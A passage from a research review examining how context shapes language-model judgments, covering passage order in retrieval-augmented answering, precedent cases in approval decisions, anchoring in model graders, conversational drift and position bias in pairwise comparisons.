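| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

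With five passages, no arrangement differed significantly from shuffling for any model or search system. With ten, the only exception was Qwen 2.5 7B with BGE and no reranker, which scored 71.0% using favoured positions and 68.9% using shuffling. The two sets of tests include 56 comparisons with shuffling, so a 5% significance threshold would produce about three exceptions by chance.

The researchers' explanation is that good search systems put gold passages and hard distractors in the same places. A hard distractor ranks highly for the same reason that a gold passage does, namely that it closely resembles what the question asks about. An arrangement that gives the top results the best positions therefore helps both, and the gains and losses roughly cancel. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B with five passages show how the two kinds of passage arrive together:

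| Search system | Questions with a hard distractor in the top five (%) | Accuracy, worst to best arrangement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37 | 51.0–51.3 |
| BM25 with reranker | 49 | 58.8–60.2 |
| BGE | 50 | 67.5–69.0 |
| BGE with reranker | 53 | 68.5–71.7 |

The better retrieval systems found more answers and more hard distractors. When the best system retrieved ten passages, the share of questions with at least one hard distractor rose to 66%.

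Cancellation probably explains only part of the result. Order can't change an answer that the model would give anyway, and Llama 3.3 70B answered about 72% of such questions correctly without any passages. With passages it reached about 75%, so their arrangement could make little difference. Qwen 2.5 7B is the more informative test because it scored only 44% without passages, and it showed the largest spread between arrangements.

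A lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that order had no effect. With the strongest search system, keeping the best passage first gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in seven of the eight combinations of four models and two list lengths. These combinations share questions, so they aren't independent, but they are weak evidence that the usual ranking slightly lowers accuracy when the question comes after the passages.

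### How far the result carries

Cuconasu and colleagues compared average accuracy, which can stay the same even when many individual answers change. A fixed rule for ordering passages can't help if the best order differs between questions.

This may be why some later studies disagree. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant documents among the top five for each query and reports substantial differences in performance. In *Finding What Matters* (2026), a system scored 51.97 when it reranked its passages and 55.97 when it used a different reordering. *ReFilter* (2026) found that standard RAG lost accuracy when its passages were shuffled. All three studies used order sensitivity to argue for their own methods, which created an incentive to look for settings where it was large. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) also reports that better ordering can help when the amount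 of context stays fixed, but it used only eight questions per condition.

Longer lists may make order more important. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) placed one chart containing the answer among other charts. As the number of charts grew from 3 to 20, the gap between the best and worst positions rose from 10.7 to 15.2 points for GPT-4o and from 3.2 to 13.7 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of this growth is due to chance, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy scores are usually further apart than those of three. Only one chart contained the answer, so no other correct chart could offset the effect of its position, as might happen in real search results.

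Text placed after the question may matter more than the order of the text before it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models and found that irrelevant chat history hurt performance most when it came after the question. In that position, models tended to respond to the last message instead of the question.

Evidence from newer models shows more clearly that the mix matters than that order doesn't. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini at high reasoning effort on questions whose answers change over time. The model scored 70.8 with only the gold documents, and 64.6, 55.6, 43.1 and 34.0 with four increasingly difficult mixes. The easiest mix used only outdated documents as distractors. Reranking the documents changed these scores by less than 3 points and never improved them. Qwen3.8-27B, also with extended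 reasoning, fell from 70.1 to 34.7. Reasoning often reduces position bias, but it doesn't protect a model from a bad enough mix.

The same distractors may not mislead every model. Cuconasu and colleagues identified hard distractors by their effect on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models and found that a wrong answer in the context influences a model more when the model already assigns it a high probability. In their experiments, the same evidence could improve a weak model's answers and make a strong model's worse.

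The largest gap in the evidence is on contested questions. The cancellation argument assumes that some passages are right and others misleading, so moving the right ones to better positions raises accuracy and moving the misleading ones there lowers it. If the passages support two defensible views, putting the top results in the best positions may favour whichever view the search system ranked higher. GroupQA's 3.5-point primacy effect comes from contexts with only one document on each side, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. None of these studies measured how often a current model reverses its conclusion when ten real search results on a contested question are reordered.

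## Do neighbouring cases and earlier reading change a verdict?

Neighbouring cases and earlier reading can both change a verdict, in some tests by far more than the order of the evidence does. For example, past cases shown beside a refund request can determine whether a model approves it, even though they describe other customers. Models tend to follow the decisions recorded on similar cases (assimilation), but the facts of those cases can also make the request look better or worse by comparison (contrast).

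### Three past cases beside a refund request

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured the two effects separately. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to apply the policy's criteria to the facts of the request. They then changed either the past cases' recorded decisions or their facts, while keeping the policy and the request the same.

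In one example, a customer asks the game store Steam to refund a co-operative game they bought nine days ago and have played for three hours. An update has since removed the online mode advertised on the store page. Steam's policy, in paraphrase, grants a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to a reviewer's discretion. The case was borderline for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved the refund in some tries and denied it in others.

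The three past cases were near-copies of the request, with the same complaint about the missing mode but a few details changed so that the policy called for denial. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, another had a ban for cheating in the game, and the third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. With "DENY" recorded on all three cases, DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries. With "APPROVE" recorded instead, it approved the request in all six, and one of its explanations cited "similar past cases". With no decisions recorded, it again approved none.

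### Decisions and facts push in opposite directions

The full experiment tested 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and the US tax authority. DeepSeek had approved each request in one to three of four preliminary tries. Every request had two sets of three near-copies, one with facts that favoured approval under the policy and one with facts that favoured denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request itself (%). Without any past cases, it did so 55.1% of the time.

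| Facts of the past cases | "DENY" recorded | No decision recorded | "APPROVE" recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour denial | 28.7 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Favour approval | 5.6 | 33.1 | 44.1 |

Changing the recorded decisions from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points, averaged over the two rows, which is assimilation to outcomes. In the middle column, where no decisions were recorded, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, which is contrast with facts.

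The Steam request suggests how the contrast might arise. In its second set of near-copies, all three customers had played for 40 to 90 minutes. Next to them, the request's three hours of play stand out as a breach of the two-hour limit, although the policy lets a reviewer make an exception. Most of the contrast came from strong cases making a request look weak. In a later run, near-copies that deserved approval lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that found no past cases, while near-copies that deserved denial raised it by 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

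Even accurate records therefore change the model's verdicts. Correctly approved near-copies lowered approval from 55.1% to 44.1%, and correctly denied ones lowered it to 28.7%. A company that added a perfectly accurate archive to this system would have made it stricter on borderline cases.

Both effects also appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, at 32.7 points for the recorded decisions and −21.0 for the facts. On a separate set of fictional policies, changing the decisions raised approval by 53.7 points in DeepSeek, 31.2 in Luna and 30.9 in Claude Haiku 5.5. Turning on DeepSeek's thinking mode reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a paired test. Some of that reduction may have come from a general shift towards denial, since thinking also lowered approval from 54.4% to 25.0% when there were no past cases.

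### Is the contrast an error?

The contrast would be a useful correction if the past cases revealed a flaw in the request, and the policy treats that flaw as decisive. It should then lower approval mainly on requests that deserve denial. To check this, three people judged 40 of the 65 requests using the written policy but no past cases, then agreed on an answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20, and found too little information to decide one.

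Facts favouring approval lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on requests that people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. The contrast therefore moved decisions away from the human answer in the first group and towards it in the second, by about the same amount, so it can't be only a correction. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so the effects could still differ a lot.

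The cause is also uncertain. DeepSeek may infer from the past cases what the request lacks and count that against it, even where the policy leaves room for discretion. Alternatively, a run of strong cases may raise the standard DeepSeek applies. An experiment could separate these explanations by using strong past cases whose strengths are unrelated to the request's weaknesses. Such cases would not show what the request lacks, so only a raised standard could lower its approval. Yao and colleagues had too few such cases to tell the two explanations apart.

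### Near-copies and close calls

A real archive may not contain three near-copies of every new request. Yao and colleagues therefore also showed DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of changing the recorded decisions shrank from 42.7 points to 9.0, and its interval just reached zero. The effect of the facts shrank only from −29.0 to −22.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

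The net effect of correctly decided cases, calculated from the published averages, depends on how closely the cases resemble the new request. When they were near-copies of it, approved cases led to about 17 points more approval than denied ones, because the decisions had a stronger effect than the facts. When they came from another request, approved cases led to about 7 points less approval than denied ones, because the facts had the stronger effect.

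The effect of recorded decisions was also small on clearer requests. On 72 requests that were mostly not borderline for DeepSeek, changing the decisions on another request's cases moved approval by 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 on the borderline ones in the same test. However, that test didn't use near-copies, which can change even verdicts that are stable without past cases. With near-copies, Luna's approval moved by 27.2 points on the 45 requests that it had decided the same way in all six tries without past cases.

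Past cases can also help. On 24 cases that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a deadline, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time when it saw each case alone and 93.8% when it also saw three correctly decided cases. When those three cases had wrong decisions recorded, it was right 81.2% of the time. The difference between correct and wrong records was not clearly above zero, but it suggests that removing past cases could lower accuracy.

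### Deciding old cases again before showing them

If recorded decisions have this much influence, one wrong record can cause wrong decisions on new requests. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard on 34 borderline requests under fictional policies. They filled an archive with 468 past cases, made a quarter of the recorded decisions wrong, and used a keyword search to pick the three most similar cases for each request. Before DeepSeek saw those cases, a verifier model decided each one again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the old one.

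The safeguard had four versions. The verifier was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5, and it either decided each case in a separate call or screened all three together and then rechecked only some of them. The goal was to reduce the shift in DeepSeek's decisions by at least 70%. The estimated reductions were 31% to 50%, with intervals that included zero, so the safeguard missed that goal.

The planned measure was hard on the verifiers, because it counted shifts in the direction of their own mistakes as well. An additional analysis asked only how far decisions moved in the direction of the wrong records, compared with decisions based on an accurate archive. The results, in percentage points, were more favourable:

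| What DeepSeek saw | Errors placed at random | Errors in the highest-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Recorded decisions, with an instruction to work them out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| A verifier's decisions (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

When the errors were in the search's top-ranked cases, telling DeepSeek to work out the old decisions again made almost no difference, but a separate verifier removed most of the shift. Hiding the decisions worked about as well as a verifier against random errors, but less well against errors in the top-ranked cases. The figures with no past cases are above zero, probably because DeepSeek also lost the guidance of accurate records.

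Verification has a drawback even when the archive is accurate. With a verifier, 21.6% to 30.4% of decisions differed from a decision based on the original records, compared with 14.7% when DeepSeek decided again from the same records. The test may also overstate how well DeepSeek verifies, since many of the archive's "correct" decisions were DeepSeek's own. Haiku's results were similar, though, so this can't explain all of the improvement.

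### Scores that depend on earlier scores

Contrast appeared in an older grading task too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with the same passages, which all had a human rating of 2. They followed either highly relevant passages (rated 3) or irrelevant ones (rated 0). There were ten queries with 20 trials each. The table gives the average score for the identical final passages:

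| Model | After 4 relevant | After 4 irrelevant | After 8 relevant | After 8 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

The columns with four or eight earlier passages had the same number of final ones. In most conditions, starting the batch with good passages lowered the later scores, an effect called threshold priming. Llama 2 70B was the exception, with a slight reversal in the longer batches. A 2013 experiment had found the same tendency in people who assess search results. These models are now old, so the effect sizes are of historical interest, but the direction agrees with the contrast that Yao and colleagues found in 2026.

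An earlier score for the same item is different, because it could be evidence of the item's quality. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score from an earlier attempt. That score was a random number below 4, but nothing available to the models showed that it was random.

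Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt contained the old score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 points. The scores from two larger Llama models barely changed. It's unclear how much the value of the old score mattered. In one creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9, so being told that a previous attempt had failed may have been enough to lower the new score. No old score was above the passing mark, so the experiment can't show whether a good one would have raised the new score.

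A second test used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the older model's label and 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a wrong label at random, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Its agreement with the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, which is clearer evidence of assimilation than the lower scores for revised texts.

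A warning to disregard the earlier result prevented any average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary numerically, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the shift, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

In a long conversation, the neighbouring cases may be ones the model itself has just decided. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on 63 items with yes/no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

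A model's most common answer over ten repeats differed from its answer in isolation in 15.3% of comparisons. Repeats of the isolated question agreed with one another about 97% of the time, so random variation probably explains only a small part of these differences. The more uncertain a model was about an item in isolation, the more its answers tended to change.

Temkit reports an average shift of about 5 points and describes it as a pull towards "no", but the published numbers don't fit that description. The score measures the change in "no" answers after negative histories (runs of rejections) and balanced ones, which averaged −11.3 and −10.1 points. After positive histories, it measures the change in "yes" answers, which averaged +5.3 points. By that definition, "yes" became more common after all three kinds of history, and most of all after negative ones.

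The probabilities in a follow-up test are consistent with this reading. On the code-review items, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 in isolation, and this rose after either a negative or a positive history. A balanced history shifted its answers in the same task by 30 points, which must have been a rise because 13% can't fall that far. The result therefore looks like contrast plus a general move towards leniency. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases before the borderline request, and approval was 9.4 points lower after three approvals than after three denials. This difference is also in the direction of contrast, but it could be due to chance.

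Most of the shift in Temkit's test came from earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation. Replacing 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", reduced the shift from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Five earlier judgments generally had about as much effect as 50.

Temkit also concludes that the position of the earlier judgments is irrelevant, but its test is weak evidence for this. Five one-sided answers had the same effect at the start, at the end or spread through a 50-turn conversation. The other 45 turns were balanced, and a fully balanced conversation produced a shift of about the same size in these two models, so the five one-sided answers may have contributed little in any position.

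### Ten rounds of debate and 80,000 words of reading

A conversation can also contain arguments about the question itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question before and after having them debate or read. They counted a shift when a model switched between two opposing answers, so the headline figures are percentages of answers that changed and don't measure how far a belief moved.

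GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of debate. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, which the model could either help with or refuse. The other model began with the opposing view and was instructed to argue for it, so this was deliberate persuasion, although without deception. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's position moved an average of 29.2 points towards the other side. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its answers.

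Reading had a smaller effect. Geng and colleagues gave models extracts of up to 80,000 words from works by political and historical figures, half conservative and half progressive. The models summarised the text, without being told to adopt its views, and then answered 51 questions on policies such as gun control and rent control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

These figures compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. A comparison with a debate or book on an unrelated subject would have shown how many answers change for other reasons, such as random variation or the length of the text. This matters most for the debates, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models had taken opposite sides. Such questions are more likely to be close calls, which a model can answer differently when asked again.

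A rough check suggests that random variation alone does not explain all of the change in the reading test. When models instead researched the same works on the web and wrote short reports, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers and Grok 4 changed 10.8%. But many of the changes after reading cancelled out, so GPT-5's answers became only 7.2 points more conservative overall after the conservative works and 1.4 points more progressive after the progressive ones.

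Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of the text mattered. They took three conservative works and hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. On ten selected questions, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers. They took this as evidence that a text's general outlook has more influence than its specific arguments. Yet Grok 4 also changed 77% to 90% of its answers when it read only the related sentences. Since nearly opposite selections of text produced similarly high rates, Grok 4's answers to these questions may be unstable whatever it reads. Checking this would require a test with an unrelated text.

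### Newer models and the missing control

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested shorter passages on newer models. The models chose between a more and a less cautious action in 24 everyday work decisions, such as whether to check something once more. Before some decisions, they read a short account of bad results, such as defects and delays, or of good ones, such as reliable performance. The prompt contained no instruction to follow the account. The table shows the percentage of the time they chose the less cautious action.

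| Model | No account | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | 6.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 82.7 |
| Five open models, average | 42.7 | 28.6 | 64.2 |

These shifts were larger in the three newer commercial models than in the open ones, whereas order effects tend to shrink in stronger models. Thinking mode increased the effect of good results by 23.5 points in Qwen3-32B, the only model the researchers compared with and without it. In the reasoning they examined, the account was described as weak evidence but still used to justify the choice.

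Both conditions in the last two columns include an account, so adding text can't by itself explain the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of opinions with a control that the debate and reading tests lacked. They showed the five open models real Reddit posts that took one side on housing, energy or working arrangements, and used neutral posts on the same topics as the control. Replacing a post with one for the opposite side moved the models' choices by 55.5 points on housing, 39.9 on energy and 27.8 on work. But a neutral post about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points on its own, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted as an effect of the opinion.

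### When is a change reasonable?

A model that changes its answer after reading something relevant may be learning from it. An account of defects can justify checking again, and a sound argument can justify changing sides in a debate. Past decisions can show how a company uses its discretion, and following them helps treat similar customers consistently. Even the leniency in Temkit's test might be partly reasonable, because the earlier answers were accurate and an overly strict model could have learned from them what counts as acceptable code.

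The Steam example is harder to defend. Under the policy, a customer banned for cheating loses the right to a refund for that game, but one of the past cases recorded an approval for such a customer. DeepSeek used the records as grounds for approval, though a careful reader would suspect an error in them.

Learning is easier to tell from error when a task has a known correct answer. Zheng and colleagues asked the five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, with all prices and specifications in the prompt. The models also read reviews of packaging, appearance and other features that weren't among the requirements. A favourable review of the wrong product raised its chance of selection by 19.2 points, and an unfavourable one raised it by 17.1. Because the two effects were so similar, the models can't have been learning from the reviewers' opinions, and merely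 mentioning the product seems to have been enough to make them choose it more often.

Irrelevant text also affected factual judgments. After reading passages about everyday activities, the open models accepted more false statements about wind energy. The increase was 14.2 points larger than for true statements, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true ones, which left less room for a rise. These errors are clearer than the shifts in cautious choices, but Zheng and colleagues didn't run the product and wind-energy tests on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.7.

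Questions without an answer key, including most moral ones, need a different approach. Researchers can vary whether the new material contains evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026) includes tests of whether models can tell evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure. Researchers can also measure beforehand how firmly a model holds a belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how well a belief persists when combined with the model's other beliefs. Among beliefs to which a model gave the same probability, those with lower stability estimates moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model and subject combinations.

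## How often does swapping two candidates change which one is chosen?

Swapping two candidates changes a recent model's choice in about one in seven to two in three cases, depending on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 changed its choice on 16% of pairs of research proposals and 66% of pairs of lightly edited stories. Unlike past cases, the candidates can't be left out of the prompt, because a comparison needs both.

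### Why developers have models compare candidates

In pairwise judging, a model sees two candidates together and picks the better one. The candidates can be answers to a question, job applicants or research papers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the models it tested as judges favoured the first answer.

Comparing candidates avoids the need for an absolute scale, which *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) gives as one reason to use comparisons when reviewing academic papers. Comparison can also be more accurate. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models look for flawed research proposals, and every model did better, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when it compared two proposals than when it scored each one alone.

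*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists systems that use the resulting rankings: leaderboards, best-of-N selection (generating several answers and keeping the top-ranked one) and reward models, which supply the signal for training other models. If position decided the verdict, training would reward an answer for its place in the prompt. Order also affects scoring against a list of criteria, where rearranging the criteria changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

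Asking for the verdict in both orders makes it possible to separate preference from position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) turns each verdict into a number from +2 (the first candidate is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for the candidate that starts in first place, and b its preference for first place itself. The original order gives v₁ = q + b and the swapped order gives v₂ = −q + b, so

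q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2

Suppose a judge rates the first candidate much better (+2) and, after the swap, rates the other candidate, now first, slightly better (+1). Then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so position counted for three times as much as content. The formula assumes the steps between verdicts are equal and the two influences add up.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) tested 15 judges with three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when the same prompt is repeated. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders, or 100% minus the flip rate. Preference fairness shows which position a judge favors, from −1 if it always picks the first candidate to +1 if it always picks the second.

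The judges compared answers from up to 30 models with those of one fixed opponent. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the opponent was a small open model. On DevBench, which covers software development, it was a human. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench (%) | Direction | Flip rate, DevBench (%) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | +0.02 | 17 | −0.13 |
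| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | +0.01 | 24 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | −0.05 | 11 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | −0.12 | 20 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30 | +0.06 | 24 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30 | +0.22 | 31 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43 | +0.18 | 77 | +0.75 |

Random variation explains little of this. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time on identical prompts, which would produce a flip rate of about 6%, not 18%. Which position a model favours is harder to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no lean on MT-Bench but favoured the second candidate on DevBench, so a lean measured on one task may not carry over to another. Answer length had very little to do with consistency.

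With three candidates, GPT-4o's verdict changed on 32% of MT-Bench questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 66%. Part of the increase comes from the stricter test, because a judge has to pick the same winner in three orders instead of two.

These judges are now old, but small current ones still flip often. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B without thinking mode. The flip rates were 17% to 38% on MT-Bench and 31% to 50% on JudgeBench, a benchmark that has a reference answer for each pair. The judges always chose their most probable next word. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the candidates changed 19 to 47.

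A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong. On the JudgeBench pairs where the verdict did not change, the four judges agreed with the reference only 60% to 69% of the time.

### Lightly edited stories and legal arguments

In April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026) announced a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Among pairs with decisive verdicts, the median model chose a different version after the swap 45% of the time. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the median model was only slightly more consistent than chance. A rate well above 50% requires a model to choose the same position in both orders more often than it would by guessing.

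Light edits may leave two stories equally good, in which case the choice between them hardly matters, but it does matter which party wins a legal dispute. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided cases after reading arguments that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had written for the two parties. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

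| Judge and reasoning setting | Results reversed (%) | First party won (%) | Consistency without arguments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low | 13.8 | 52.6 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 17.2 | 50.9 | 93 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 31.0 | 54.3 | 86 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal | 57.8 | 51.3 | 72 |

None of these four judges had a statistically clear lean towards either party, yet GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning reversed more than half its decisions. It must have favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

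The last column gives a rough baseline for how stable the judges were. GPT-5.1 at its low setting was inconsistent about 11% of the time even without arguments, so order may explain little of its 13.8%. But that baseline used a different prompt, and repeating the full arguments in the same order would have been a better control. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did repeat identical comparisons of answers to general prompts, and measured flip rates of 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

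### Résumés, paint colours and weak preferences

Position might only break ties, or it might override a real preference. To distinguish these, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three models to choose the stronger of two résumés for a job, such as nurse or journalist, or the better of two colours for a child's room. Both options in each pair came from the same one of four quality levels. The table shows how often each model picked the first résumé (%), with the temperature set to 1 so that answers could vary.

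| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

All three models favoured the first résumé when both were excellent and the second when both were weak. The pattern was generally the same for colours. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model that Yin and colleagues tested only on colours, picked the first colour 91% of the time at the highest level and 2% at the lowest. Llama 3 8B's rate of picking the first résumé ranged from 83% to 0% across the four levels, so its average of 43% could be mistaken for a mild lean towards the second.

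The researchers deliberately chose pairs in which neither option won consistently, so these percentages don't show how often order would decide an ordinary comparison. They suggest that models may compare each option with an internal standard, which helps the first option if it is above the standard and hurts it if it is below. This doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one of three plain colours 83% of the time.

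To look for hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues compared answers at two temperatures. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a tie and an overridden preference look identical: the same position wins in both orders. At temperature 1, repeated requests in both orders can reveal that one option wins slightly more often. They define three cases:

- **Robust preference:** one option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
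- **Fragile preference:** position decides at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- **Indifference:** position decides at temperature 0, and each option wins half the time at temperature 1.

For example, suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins. If we add uniform noise between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second, or 62.5% overall. These rates reflect the model's preference for B, whereas a single answer at temperature 0 would show only the effect of position.

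With 600 comparisons for each pair, the models had a statistically clear preference in 8 of 12 colour pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. Order can therefore make a model choose its less preferred option. But most preferences were slight. The preferred option won only 54% to 57% of the time in nine of these 13 pairs, and the largest split was 66% to 34%, when Llama 3 8B judged two mediocre résumés. Claude 3 Haiku had no clear preference in any résumé pair, so tie-breaking could explain all its order effects on résumés. The test also measures only the models' own preferences, and no outside expert decided which résumé in a pair was better.

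The order of candidates can matter to applicants even if it mostly breaks ties. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman at temperature 0, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. An audit for gender bias that ignored order would miss the larger effect of position.

### Finding a flaw in only one order

*Tampered ML* has an answer key, so it is easier to tell errors from differences in taste. It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other is a copy with one planted flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than the method it is compared with. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes about 2% of the text. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder proposal each time.

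The strongest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs. (Fable 5 declined some pairs, and its figure uses Opus 5's answers for those.) Their accuracy was 86% to 88% when each order was counted separately. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts as half correct on the second measure and as wrong on the first, so the flip rate is twice the difference between the two measures, or somewhere between 14% and 20%. The published counts give exact rates for other models. For pairs that a model got right in only one order, the last column shows how often its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw.

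| Model | Flip rate (%) | Explained the planted flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1 | 88.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.8 | 92.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 23.4 | 92.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.3 | 75.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 92.0 |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an unselected set of proposals, because the researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. Each model also answered only once per order, so some flips must be random. But random errors would favor the first and second proposals equally, and when a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound proposal first, so the model had picked the first proposal both times.

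The last column suggests that these models were not just guessing. Opus 4.6 usually understood the flaw in one order and still chose the flawed proposal in the other. In one example, a model called excluding failed cases a warning sign in one order and praised it as a good way to isolate an effect in the other. One weakness of this evidence is that the two proposals differ in only one place, so a model that leaned towards the sound one for any reason would probably have pointed there to justify its choice. Ebadian and colleagues made this less likely by requiring the model to give the right reason as well as the right passage.

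On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models were still less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound proposal came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence could not show an effect. A system that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore send different cases depending on an arbitrary order, even if every verdict was correct.

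Ebadian and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning alone does not explain the drop in confidence, because Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and three other models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. However, confidence was recorded at only three levels, so small drops on those pairs could have been missed.

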